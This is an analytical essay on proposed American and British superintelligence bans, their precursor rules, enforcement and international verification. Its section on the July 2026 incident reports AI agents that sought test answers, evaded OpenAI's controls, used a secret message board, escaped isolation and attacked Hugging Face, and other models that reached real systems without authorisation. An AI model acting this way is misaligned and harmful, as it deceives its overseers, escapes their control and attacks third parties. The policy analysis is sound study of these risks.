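The American bill's temporary pause avoids the problem of comparing AI with people by applying to "advanced" systems, defined as those that took at least 10^25 operations to train. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the figure every year. The pause would start at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, Stan reports, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would also have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

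During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one. The Standard's account implies that models already on the market could stay there. The best available models would therefore stay roughly as they are.

The rule against modification would cover Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train and that anyone can download. A university that fine-tuned it on medical records would break the rule, even though the model is more than two years old and much weaker than the latest ones. The rule would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a dangerous flaw, unless the law made an exception.

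The pause would not cover the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model, which took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. The annual adjustments are presumably meant to keep up with better training methods.

### AI that could overpower the state

The British bill defines the systems it would ban without comparing them to human intelligence. ControlAI published its draft on 7 September 2026, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), and the Labour MP Alex Sobel presented the bill to Parliament the next day. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped write it, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* page.

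Clause 3 of ControlAI's draft defines a superintelligent system as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Those authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

A system could meet this definition without being intelligent in most respects. A specialised hacking program would probably qualify if it could shut down army and police communications. A system that outperformed every living scientist would be legal if it had no means of defeating the authorities, though it is hard to be confident that such a system would lack the means.

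The definition also does not require the system to act on its own. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes an earlier proposal by Sobel that defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Clause 3 drops the word "autonomously", so it could cover a system that terrorists used as a weapon.

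It is less clear how the definition applies to a system locked in a secure building, since it arguably cannot damage national security while it stays there. But under clause 8, a court deciding whether a developer was reckless considers only precautions meant to prevent the development of a superintelligent system, not those meant to manage its risks, so a company that built one could not cite the building's security in its defence.

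The ban applies to the government as well as companies, so the armed forces could not build a superintelligent system for national defence. Each day an offence continues counts as a further offence.

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers will not support the bill but may consider narrower measures on threats to national security. In an article for PoliticsHome, Sobel accepts that the bill may not produce an international agreement by itself, but he wants it to make the government confront the threat. He quotes Geoffrey Irving, until recently chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, as saying that the best plan is not to build superintelligent AI yet.

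### Precursors

A ban on only finished superintelligence could easily come too late, so both bills also restrict things that might lead to it. The British bill calls these things "precursors" and divides them into resources, skills and accelerants.

A precursor resource is something measurable that a developer needs in order to build superintelligence. The home secretary would have to designate compute as one, counting only chips and systems meant mainly for AI. The bill provides for monitoring compute but does not limit how many operations a developer may use.

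The four precursor skills, covered in clause 13, are hacking, manipulation, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. The home secretary could add others with Parliament's approval. A system has one of these skills only if it can use it "independently". A model that writes code for a hacker who picks the target and directs the attack is not acting independently. The model is acting independently if it picks the target and pays someone to plug a device into a computer there, because that person is only carrying out its instructions.

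A precursor accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The only one the bill names is automated AI research and development.

The American bill's equivalent is a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. According to the 3 September summary, the new agency would also have to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as defying shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks.

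| Ability | American sponsors' lists | British bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developing weapons of mass destruction | Includes helping a person design them | Only without meaningful human direction |
| Attacking computers | Unauthorised attacks | Only without meaningful human direction |
| Deceiving people | Any deception of humans | Only persuading them to do serious harm |
| Improving AI | A system changing its own functions | AI doing AI research without human approval |
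| Resisting shutdown | Named | Not named |
| Acquiring money | Not named | Named |

Accounts differ on whether the American bill would ban a system with one of the listed traits. Roll Call reports that it would, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. If the list is a ban, "deceive humans" is far too broad, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie when asked. The British definition of manipulation is more careful, covering getting people to do things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm or endanger the public. It excludes persuading people to express opinions that human rights law protects.

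The American list is stronger on weapons. The most likely way to misuse a current model is probably for a person with bad intentions to ask it for help, and the British requirement of independence excludes this case.

### The British ban on automated AI research

Clause 14 makes it an offence to intentionally pursue automated AI research. This covers AI systems that do a substantial part of the work of building other AI systems, such as proposing experiments, designing training methods, generating data or designing chips. The ban applies only if the AI determines or materially influences the aims, designs or methods of the research, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

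Suppose a researcher asks a team of agents to find a better training method overnight. The agents choose several ideas, test them and train a new model with the best one. This would be illegal because nobody approved the ideas or the design beforehand. The same work would be legal if the agents stopped after each stage and waited for the researcher to approve the next.

A company might stay within the law even if its researcher approved 50 plans an hour without reading them. The bill disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines precursor skills, but it has no such wording for research approvals.

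The ban would affect work that leading companies already do, as METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. Casar has similar concerns and says the American bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human input. His bill focuses on what a system can do, which an inspector would test on the model. Under the British bill, an inspector would use project plans and approval records to examine how the company organises its research.

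The British ban also has no exception for safety research. Its list of restricted work includes designing evaluation methods and testing AI systems, so a company that let AI agents plan and run their own safety tests would commit the same offence as one that let them design a more powerful model.

### Recklessness

Under clause 7, a person commits an offence by intentionally trying to develop superintelligence or by recklessly disregarding the risk of doing so. Helping to develop it is also an offence, and the bill defines help to include any work designed to materially improve a precursor skill. A company that deliberately trained a model to break into computers autonomously would therefore commit the bill's most serious offence, even if the model was far from superintelligent.

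To prove recklessness, the prosecution must show that the activity carried a substantial risk of producing superintelligence or helping to produce it. It must also show that the person did not properly consider the risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped.

The bill makes both steps easier to prove. A court presumes a substantial risk if the activity materially improved a precursor skill. If the developer broke the safety rules made under clause 13, such as those on filtering training data, and the breach was connected with the risk, that is enough to prove recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

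Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, got much better at hacking although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. If Moonshot had trained it in Britain under this law, a court would presume a substantial risk. Moonshot could reply that it had filtered the training data and measured the result. The court would have to consider those precautions, how foreseeable the risk was, and whether the company had ignored any warnings or test results. Moonshot would have a reasonable defence. A second company that repeated the experiment without precautions would have a much weaker one, because it is now well known that training on general coding can improve hacking.

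Much depends on what counts as a "material" improvement. Clause 13 defines it as one that an expert evaluator would consider meaningful, but only for that clause. The draft does not define the word for the more serious offences in clause 7. A subsection on autonomous research also refers to itself by mistake. Parliament could easily correct both faults, but a criminal court could not ignore them if they remained.

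### Five systems under each definition

The table applies each definition to systems that exist or could soon exist. "Purpose bans" means Article 5 and the Texas law.

| System | Purpose bans | US ban on superintelligence | UK clause 3 | US pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model of late 2026 | No | Depends on which humans it must surpass | Probably not | Probably |
| 1,000 agents running a weaker model | No | Only if the team counts as one system | Depends on what the team can do | No |
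| A narrow biological design model | No | No, but may have a precursor trait | Probably not | Usually not |
| A model that someone makes dangerous after release | Only if the new use is on a list | Clearly covered only after the change | Only after the change | Only above the threshold |
| The models in the Hugging Face incident | No | Probably not, but had dangerous capabilities | Probably not, but had a precursor skill | Unknown |

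A model like Astra has no forbidden purpose, and nobody has shown that it could defeat the British armed forces and police. Under the American ban, a regulator might have to order the model's destruction if they compared it with typical adults, but would probably leave it alone if they compared it with leading specialists in each field. The pause would let OpenAI keep selling the model but not improve it.

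The team of agents is harder to classify. Suppose each agent runs the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example. None of them surpasses people in most domains, and the model stays below the compute threshold however many copies run. Together, though, 1,000 agents could divide up a task, check each other's work and keep going all night. Their developer could argue that they are 1,000 separate systems, and a regulator could reply that shared software and a shared goal make them one. The British definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a team, since it requires only behaviour that adapts in ways the developers did not fully specify. The bill seems to have been written with this problem in mind, because the home secretary's annual report would have to cover the "aggregation or coalescence" of capabilities, though that is only a duty to report.

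A narrow biological model may be excellent at designing proteins or DNA but useless at everything else, so it doesn't surpass people in most domains, and it cannot plan or carry out an attack. Most such models also fall below the compute threshold. Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers left certain viral genomes out of its training data, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, its training took 2.2 × 10^24 operations. Only the American precursor list clearly covers such a model, and only if the model would help someone design a weapon. Under the British bill, a design tool used by a scientist is not independent, but it might become part of an independent system if somebody connected it to an AI agent that chose the targets and ordered the materials.

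That last step is also a way to make a model dangerous after release without any training. The September 3 summary would have covered a model that someone could "easily" modify, but did not define "easily". Restoring the biological knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out, for example, would be much easier for a government than for an amateur. Under the British bill, the person who makes the change is the obvious offender, but the original developer might also be guilty of recklessly helping if the danger was foreseeable when it published the weights.

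### The July 2026 incident

The sponsors of the American bill cite the July 2026 incident, in which AI agents being tested escaped from OpenAI's isolated environment, as evidence that a ban is urgent. According to a Washington Post account quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'*, the agents searched for the answers to a test. They evaded the company's internal controls, set up a secret message board to communicate, and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI worked out what they had done only after the attack was over. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI later acknowledged the agents had also accessed four other publicly available services.

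Other companies then disclosed their own incidents. Anthropic's Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and entered the real systems of three organisations. One of Meta's models hacked another company after a configuration mistake gave it internet access.

The bans based on purpose would not have helped, because OpenAI did not build or sell the agents for a forbidden use and did not intend the attack. The definitions of superintelligence in both bills probably would not have covered the agents either. The agents probably did not surpass people in most domains, and although they escaped a company's controls, that falls far short of defeating a state.

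The precursor rules fit much better. The agents gained unauthorised access to computers without human direction, which is almost exactly the British definition of the cyberattack skill. If the work had taken place in Britain, a court would mainly have had to decide whether OpenAI had trained the models to get better at this and, if not, whether it had been reckless. The American list of dangerous capabilities also includes unauthorised cyberattacks.

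It is harder to say whether the pause would have prevented the incident. OpenAI has not published the models' training compute. Sam McCandlish remarked that the 10^26 threshold left the incident outside regulation, which suggests that the models' training compute was below that level, but it could still have been above 10^25. Even if it was, a test inside the company might not count as training, modification or deployment, which are the activities the pause covers. If the models had already existed when the pause began, OpenAI might have been free to run the same test.

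### Objections to the definitions

Critics can fairly object that there is no agreed test for superintelligence. In November 2025, the British government said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" about the concept, although it took the possibility seriously (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A regulator applying the American definition would need a list of domains, a way to measure performance in each, and a decision about which humans to compare the system with. A regulator applying clause 3 would have to predict the outcome of a conflict between a machine and the state, which no laboratory test can reproduce.

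Supporters in the House of Lords reply that Britain has set a limit before the science arrived. Their example, in Westminster Brief's record of a debate there, is the Warnock committee on fertility treatment, which proposed that scientists should not keep human embryos in a laboratory for more than 14 days. The rule became a standard in other countries long before anyone could keep an embryo alive that long. This is a good precedent for acting early, but the rule has worked partly because days are easy to count, and nobody can count domains or degrees of control over the army in the same way. It is therefore a much better precedent for the compute threshold, or for a rule that people must approve each stage of AI research, than for either definition of superintelligence.

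ControlAI's draft partly answers the objection by relying on precursor skills, which are easier to measure. For example, an evaluator can give a model a set of computer systems to attack and count how many it enters. The home secretary could specify such tests and the scores that would count as evidence of a material improvement, although the scores would not be conclusive. In practice, a system's classification would probably depend mostly on these skills, and clause 3 would mainly explain why they matter.

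Developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. A ban on superintelligence could therefore take effect only once the dangerous system exists, when someone may already have copied its weights. Supporters would therefore regulate earlier steps. A developer can calculate training compute before a run begins, the American bill requires development plans in advance, and the British offence does not depend on a finished superintelligent system. These measures make a surprise less likely but can't rule it out. A recklessness test only works for dangers that a careful developer could have foreseen, and the first company to discover a new one may have acted reasonably.

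ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, objects that a ban would block useful systems. Its president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research and lower costs for families. ITIF was responding to the 3 September announcement, and its criticism applies most strongly to that day's wording, which could have covered models that only matched human abilities. Casar says he also hopes for medical breakthroughs and that the bill would not pause all AI. The compute threshold partly supports his claim, because specialised scientific models such as Evo 2 fall well below it, though a general model able to plan a whole drug research programme probably would not.

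The British bill makes less allowance for benefits. Good intentions are no defence for anyone who intentionally develops superintelligence or helps to, and neither is following a voluntary safety code or doing the work as part of other research. A security company that trained an autonomous hacking agent to find flaws in hospital software could be guilty on the same terms as one that trained it to rob banks. The reasoning is that a model's skills do not depend on why someone taught them. This is true, but the law could license defensive work under close supervision instead of banning it all.

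Some supporters accept that a ban would give up real benefits. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the American bill because he does not think anyone should gamble on superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times quoted him as saying it "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Others who worry about the same risks want something less sweeping. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

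The strongest of these objections is to relying on intent, because the companies involved in the 2026 incidents did not mean to cause them. Texas's rule would not cover accidents of this kind. Recklessness is a better test, and both bills use it. The Standard reports that individuals could face prison under the American bill for recklessly breaking certain provisions. The recklessness test also suits cases against companies, which often have test results and internal warnings that show what they knew. But a prosecutor can use those records only if the company kept them and an inspector can obtain them.

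## Enforcing a ban within one country

ControlAI's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would let the British home secretary inspect developers, order them to preserve evidence, and halt their work. The Sanders–Casar bill would create a new American department to do similar work. The British draft sets out each step in more detail, which makes it easier to see how a suspected violation would be handled.

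Suppose a start-up in Leeds rents 3,200 H100 chips from a data centre in Wales. A support engineer there notices that the start-up's software agents are designing and launching training runs at night, when none of the start-up's staff are logged in. This looks like automated AI research, which clause 14 prohibits unless a person approves each important stage.

### The supplier's report and the inspection

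Under ControlAI's draft, the data centre would have to report its suspicions about the start-up because it supplies compute. The home secretary would publish guidance on warning signs, and the civil penalty for failing to report would depend partly on how much the failure could foreseeably have increased the risk of superintelligence. Because suspicion is enough to require a report, cautious suppliers might report every unusual customer, as banks often do with possible money laundering. The draft has no rule against warning the customer, so a start-up that heard about the report could copy its model before anyone arrived.

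The home secretary could then authorise a challenge inspection, made at short notice to check compliance or follow up a suspicion. Inspectors could visit a regulated provider of computing power without any suspicion, but the safest legal ground for inspecting the start-up is a reasonable suspicion that it is pursuing superintelligence or automated AI research. The supplier's report would probably be enough to meet that test. The inspectors would not need a judge's warrant, but they must show their authority, come at a reasonable time and stay out of private homes. They could not use this power to search a researcher's flat, even if the researcher kept a copy of the model there.

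On site, inspectors can copy records, demand explanations and test the AI system with technical help from the company. They could give its agents a research problem and see whether they start training a new model without waiting for approval. The inspectors can forbid staff to watch the tests or keep detailed results, which makes it harder for the company to train its next model to pass. This secrecy could complicate a prosecution. The home secretary may disclose only general conclusions from the tests, while a defendant would normally expect to see the evidence, so prosecutors might have to rely on the company's own records.

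### Orders to keep evidence and stop work

The home secretary could issue three kinds of order, each with its own legal test. Anyone who defied one without a reasonable excuse, or obstructed an inspector, could go to prison for up to two years, pay a fine, or both.

| Order | What the home secretary must reasonably believe | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation notice | Data or equipment may be relevant to an investigation or other work under the act | Whatever the notice specifies |
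| Suspension notice | The recipient has broken the law or is likely to, and continuing creates a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | Whatever the notice specifies |
| Emergency direction | A precursor skill has reached or is near a level that threatens national security, and the order is necessary | Up to six months, renewable |

The preservation notice should come first, ideally before the inspectors arrive, because staff can delete a log in seconds. It forbids deleting or altering material but not copying it.

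A suspension notice could make the start-up halt its agents or stop using the chips. The draft sets no maximum period and provides no appeal to a tribunal, so the start-up would have to ask a court for judicial review. Emergency directions have tighter limits, although they deal with greater dangers. The home secretary must state the evidence, consider milder measures and give Parliament reasons for any renewal. A home secretary who could use either power would therefore have an incentive to choose the suspension notice.

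An emergency direction does not require anyone to have broken the law. If OpenAI's tests of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had been taking place in Britain, the home secretary could have stopped the tests without first deciding whether the company had been reckless.

If the start-up ignored the stop orders, the quickest remedy would be for the data centre to cut off the company's access to its chips. But neither order can be served on the data centre, because a suspension notice can only go to someone who has broken the law, and an emergency direction only to someone who develops or operates the AI system. The home secretary could try clause 28, which requires anyone who has received an inspector's demand or a preservation notice to give reasonable assistance. An explicit power to order a supplier to disconnect a customer would be much safer.

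### Prosecution, forfeiture and destruction

A prosecutor would have to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt, which could take years. An individual convicted of developing, deploying or operating a superintelligent system could get life in prison. Clause 18 applies the same penalties to automated AI research, so the start-up's founders could face a life sentence even if their agents never came close to superintelligence. The judge would have to consider their seniority, the precautions they took and whether they cooperated.

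The maximum fine for a company is £18 million or, if its worldwide turnover exceeds £180 million, 10% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of £50 billion could be fined £5 billion, plus about £6.8 million for each day the offence continued. By comparison, the EU's maximum fine for a bad training data summary is 3% of turnover.

After a conviction for one of the main superintelligence offences, the court must order the company to forfeit the relevant weights, datasets, source code, documents and hardware, including every copy. It must then have them destroyed unless investigators need them. The draft makes no exception for safety researchers who want to study the model, or for innocent owners. Read literally, it might require the court to destroy the data centre's chips, worth about $80 million, because a customer had used them to commit a crime. A supplier that knew this would be reluctant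 to report anyone.

Forfeiture also depends on a conviction. If a careful developer produced a superintelligent system through an unforeseeable accident, it would have committed no offence by developing it, so no court could order the system's destruction under this clause. The home secretary would have to issue and keep renewing an emergency direction, which can require any "necessary and proportionate" step.

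### The American penalties

The Sanders–Casar bill would put a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence in charge, advised by a board of experts. The department would monitor leading systems throughout their life cycle. Individuals who broke or tried to get around the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar liken to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action to dissolve the company, cancel its charter and end its business permanently.

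The threat of dissolution would frighten a start-up, but a large company might doubt that the government would carry it out. Dissolving Google because one team had fine-tuned a model during the pause would also shut down the email and cloud services that millions of people rely on. The British fine is more believable because a court can adjust it to the offence. Dissolution might also leave the models in use, because liquidators usually sell a company's assets to pay its creditors, and the weights could be among the most valuable. The new department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a weaker model developed in breach of the pause might be sold.

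### Self-reporting and whistleblowers

An engineer inside the start-up would know about the night-time research long before the data centre's operator did. She might also have helped to build the agents. Under clause 22, the law would treat anyone who took part in a company's offence as having committed it too. To defend herself, she would have to show that she did not intend to take part in such work, could not reasonably have known about it, and had taken all reasonable steps to avoid it. The second point would be hard to prove if she already suspected something.

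ControlAI tries to encourage people like the engineer to come forward. Its draft would require the home secretary to set up secure, anonymous channels to a law enforcement body and to make retaliation against whistleblowers a crime. Whistleblowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches would get immunity. But the immunity covers only prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, on enforcement, and the offences that carry life sentences are in Parts 2 and 3. This is probably a drafting mistake, and Parliament could fix it by changing one word, but until it did, no lawyer could safely advise her to speak.

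Under a separate scheme, companies could report their own accidents without facing charges, provided they had taken the required precautions. Someone who reported another person's offence before coming under investigation would get reduced liability. The offences, which can carry life in prison, would take effect three months after the bill passes, but the home secretary would have six months to set up both schemes. People who report could therefore go without either scheme's protection for up to three months.

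Severe penalties can weaken deterrence if they discourage people from reporting. If an offence carries a ten-year sentence and a 30% chance of detection, an offender can expect three years on average. If Parliament doubles the sentence to twenty years, but frightened colleagues stop reporting and the chance of detection falls to 10%, the average drops to two years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed what their models had done in the July 2026 incidents, but their lawyers would surely have urged more caution about disclosure if executives had faced prison for recklessness.

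Harsh penalties can also encourage reporting, provided that immunity is certain. Competition authorities offer immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses, and the offer is worth more when fines are heavy. An engineer who reports a breach cannot count on immunity if it depends on whether officials later decide that she took reasonable steps to prevent the breach. A clear rule granting immunity to the first person to report would help officials detect breaches more than a longer prison sentence would.

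### What OpenAI's pause shows

OpenAI has shown that a leading developer can stop its most advanced work. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It now trains such models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Axios had reported in August that the company was pausing some reinforcement learning for two weeks.

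Sanders's office complained in early September that no company had taken "meaningful steps" to honour its promises to halt dangerous work, according to MeriTalk. The complaint was already a little unfair to OpenAI and became more so later that month. A regulator could reasonably require other developers to build a halt system like OpenAI's. But OpenAI's 11-day pause was much less of a burden than one lasting years would be, and the company could decide for itself when to resume.

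The pause is weak evidence of how an unwilling developer would behave, because OpenAI itself identified the problem, chose which models to stop and controlled the machines. A company that wanted to continue could run some jobs outside its central system or falsely claim to have halted. Inspectors would need independent evidence, such as the data centre's records of power use and network traffic. Stopping a model's output also leaves the weights intact, so the developer could start again after the inspectors left.

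The 35 seconds start when the order is given, so they don't include the time it takes someone to notice that an order is needed. Nobody at OpenAI noticed the need during the July attack.

### Where enforcement could fail

A court can order the destruction of every copy of a model, but officials can destroy only the copies they find. They therefore have to stop an open-weight model before it is published. The bill would make it an offence to run a superintelligent system in Britain, but the police would struggle to find thousands of people who had downloaded one. Foreign releases are even harder to police, because the bill could punish someone in Britain who trained Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to hack better, but not Moonshot, which built the model abroad.

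Clause 38 exempts work carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. The ban would still cover a London company that rented chips in Norway if its researchers designed and ran the project from London, because the clause counts organisational steps as well as computing. If the researchers moved to Norway too, the company would probably be exempt. If a board in London still approved the budget, a court would have to decide whether that amounted to a "substantial part" of the work. Moving chips is easier than moving people, so the ban would constrain Google DeepMind somewhat, since it has its headquarters in London, but would do little to stop a small team willing to relocate.

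The British government used a similar argument when it rejected a proposed "kill switch", a legal power to shut down dangerous AI in an emergency. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), relaying a BBC report, says the government rejected it because blocking a model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere or if others built it abroad. This is a good argument against relying on a national law alone, but it is less convincing against having one at all, since a British law could still prevent a disaster that started in Britain. An American ban would reach further because many leading developers are American, and the Sanders–Casar bill would also use export controls to slow development abroad.

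State projects are another weak point. The British ban applies to the government, but the part of the draft on inspections and stop orders does not specify whether those powers do too. British courts generally assume that an act does not bind the Crown, meaning the state, unless it states or clearly implies otherwise. Even if the powers did apply, the home secretary would have to send inspectors into a defence laboratory under a fellow minister's control. In the United States, the president would appoint the head of the department responsible for the ban, so a president who wanted a military superintelligence could choose someone unlikely to object.

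Regulators may also lack the staff and equipment to understand what they inspect. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the American government's centre for AI standards gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. With $10 million, the centre could buy 400 H100s, an eighth of the number the start-up in Leeds is using. The British home secretary could delegate inspections to a public authority, and the institute would be the obvious source of experts. But moving its testers to inspections would leave it with fewer people for research.

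Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, warns that the American department could become politicised because it would decide which systems may proceed. The column also cites losses at the Postal Service and Amtrak, but admits they prove little about AI regulation. The worry about politics is more serious because the pause depends on the department's staffing and rules. An administration that favoured the pause could leave posts empty, while one that opposed it could fill them quickly and write weak rules.

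A British home secretary could abuse the suspension notice in a similar way, for instance by using it to delay a company that had criticised the government. A time limit and a right of appeal to a specialist tribunal would reduce this risk. Neither safeguard would make an emergency harder to handle if the notice stayed in force during the appeal.

### Support and prospects

The British bill has considerable support in Parliament but not from the government. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, and that the government called it the wrong approach. Alex Sobel writes in his PoliticsHome article that more than 125 parliamentarians belong to a coalition that recognises superintelligence as a security threat. That coalition supports binding rules for the most powerful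 AI, which is a looser commitment than supporting this bill.

The Commons was due to consider the bill at second reading, the first debate on its principles, on 13 November, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber, so MPs probably did not debate the bill on 13 November. Private members' bills often run out of time, and MPs can then postpone them by shouting "Object", as they did to a list of bills in a 2025 sitting recorded by Westminster Brief.

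Burnham has become more worried about AI but has not endorsed a ban. On 30 November he warned that systems able to improve themselves without human control were bringing the world to a "dangerous tipping point", according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement. Business Quarter reported in December that he wants international principles to be agreed before a British AI bill.

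In the United States, some employees of AI companies have endorsed the ban. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking for himself, said the "most likely outcome" of the current path was an existential catastrophe, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The technology policy think tank ITIF opposes the bill, which also conflicts with President Trump's general approach to AI. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, the Associated Press reports.

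The midterm elections improved the bill's chances less than they might seem to. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

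Many Democrats may also prefer milder measures. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Representative Yassamin Ansari, however, has called for a pause and a permanent ban. Voters backed many local limits on data centres in November, but Landes notes that their main concerns were electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so the results are weak evidence of support for a ban on superintelligence.

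### The White House Accord

The Trump administration relies on voluntary commitments. In June, the president signed an order creating a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the law firm Arnold & Porter discusses in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

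*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know which standards to apply. The companies will also choose the auditors, who may hesitate to upset a client.

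Because the accord is voluntary, a company that missed the deadline would break a promise to the president but would not face the prison sentences or dissolution in the Sanders–Casar bill. But the auditors could be inside the companies within weeks, while both bans might never become law. If Congress later passed one, the auditors' reports could help prosecutors show what a company had known about its models, and when.

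## Verifying a ban between countries

An international ban on superintelligence would close the gap that national laws leave, but each government would have to believe that its rivals were obeying it. If the United States and China agreed to stop large training runs and one secretly continued, that country might gain a lasting military advantage. A government that expects its rival to cheat therefore has a reason to cheat first.

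Inspections would reduce that fear, but they expose secrets. Unlike a missile, a model's weights can fit on a memory card, so an inspector could leave with them. An enemy could also use a register of data centres to choose targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the locations of their nuclear bases despite the same danger, and worry more about weights and algorithms, which a rival could use directly.

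### The MIRI draft agreement

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, have written a full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors would rarely need to apply that definition, because the treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

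The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. A technical body would do the daily work, subject to a veto by either country. Other countries could join the treaty, but they would have no vote unless the council admitted them, and the council could amend the text without them.

Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. That limit is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar bill would pause development, and it would rule out the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example. People could keep using existing models, but could not add more than 10^23 operations of training to one. For new runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, the developer would have to submit its code and data and get written approval from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese. A university in Ohio that wanted to train a model on 16 chips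 for three weeks would need both approvals. The technical body could make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous and because algorithms may improve. If algorithmic efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, a model trained legally two years after signing could match one that took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train at the start.

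The draft therefore also restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose models, methods for training across scattered sites, and improved AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this research to supervise and which to ban, and members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. The paper acknowledges that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argues that limits on compute would not last without it.

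Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing models on them. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards.

The treaty gives members 120 days to gather these chips. Its drafters expect to have clusters of more than 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but they allow two years for the smallest. The 120-day deadline therefore looks unrealistic for many universities and small companies.

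Countries outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If there were credible evidence that any country was building superintelligence, a member could respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or air strikes. The council would review an attack, but the member would not need its permission. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but an attacked country that had never signed the treaty would have made no such promise.

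A member could leave on 12 months' notice if it first gave up or destroyed its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues concede that this would be hard to enforce, since North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

They also say the agreement would give up useful AI, end America's lead, risk leaks of sensitive information, hurt industry and give governments powers they could abuse. They thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if adopted at once, but advances in AI could undermine it. When Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the proposal in conference proceedings in July, they still saw no political will for it. MIRI's *Summary* describes a gradual route in which the two countries first share limited information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits.

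### When one side suspects the other

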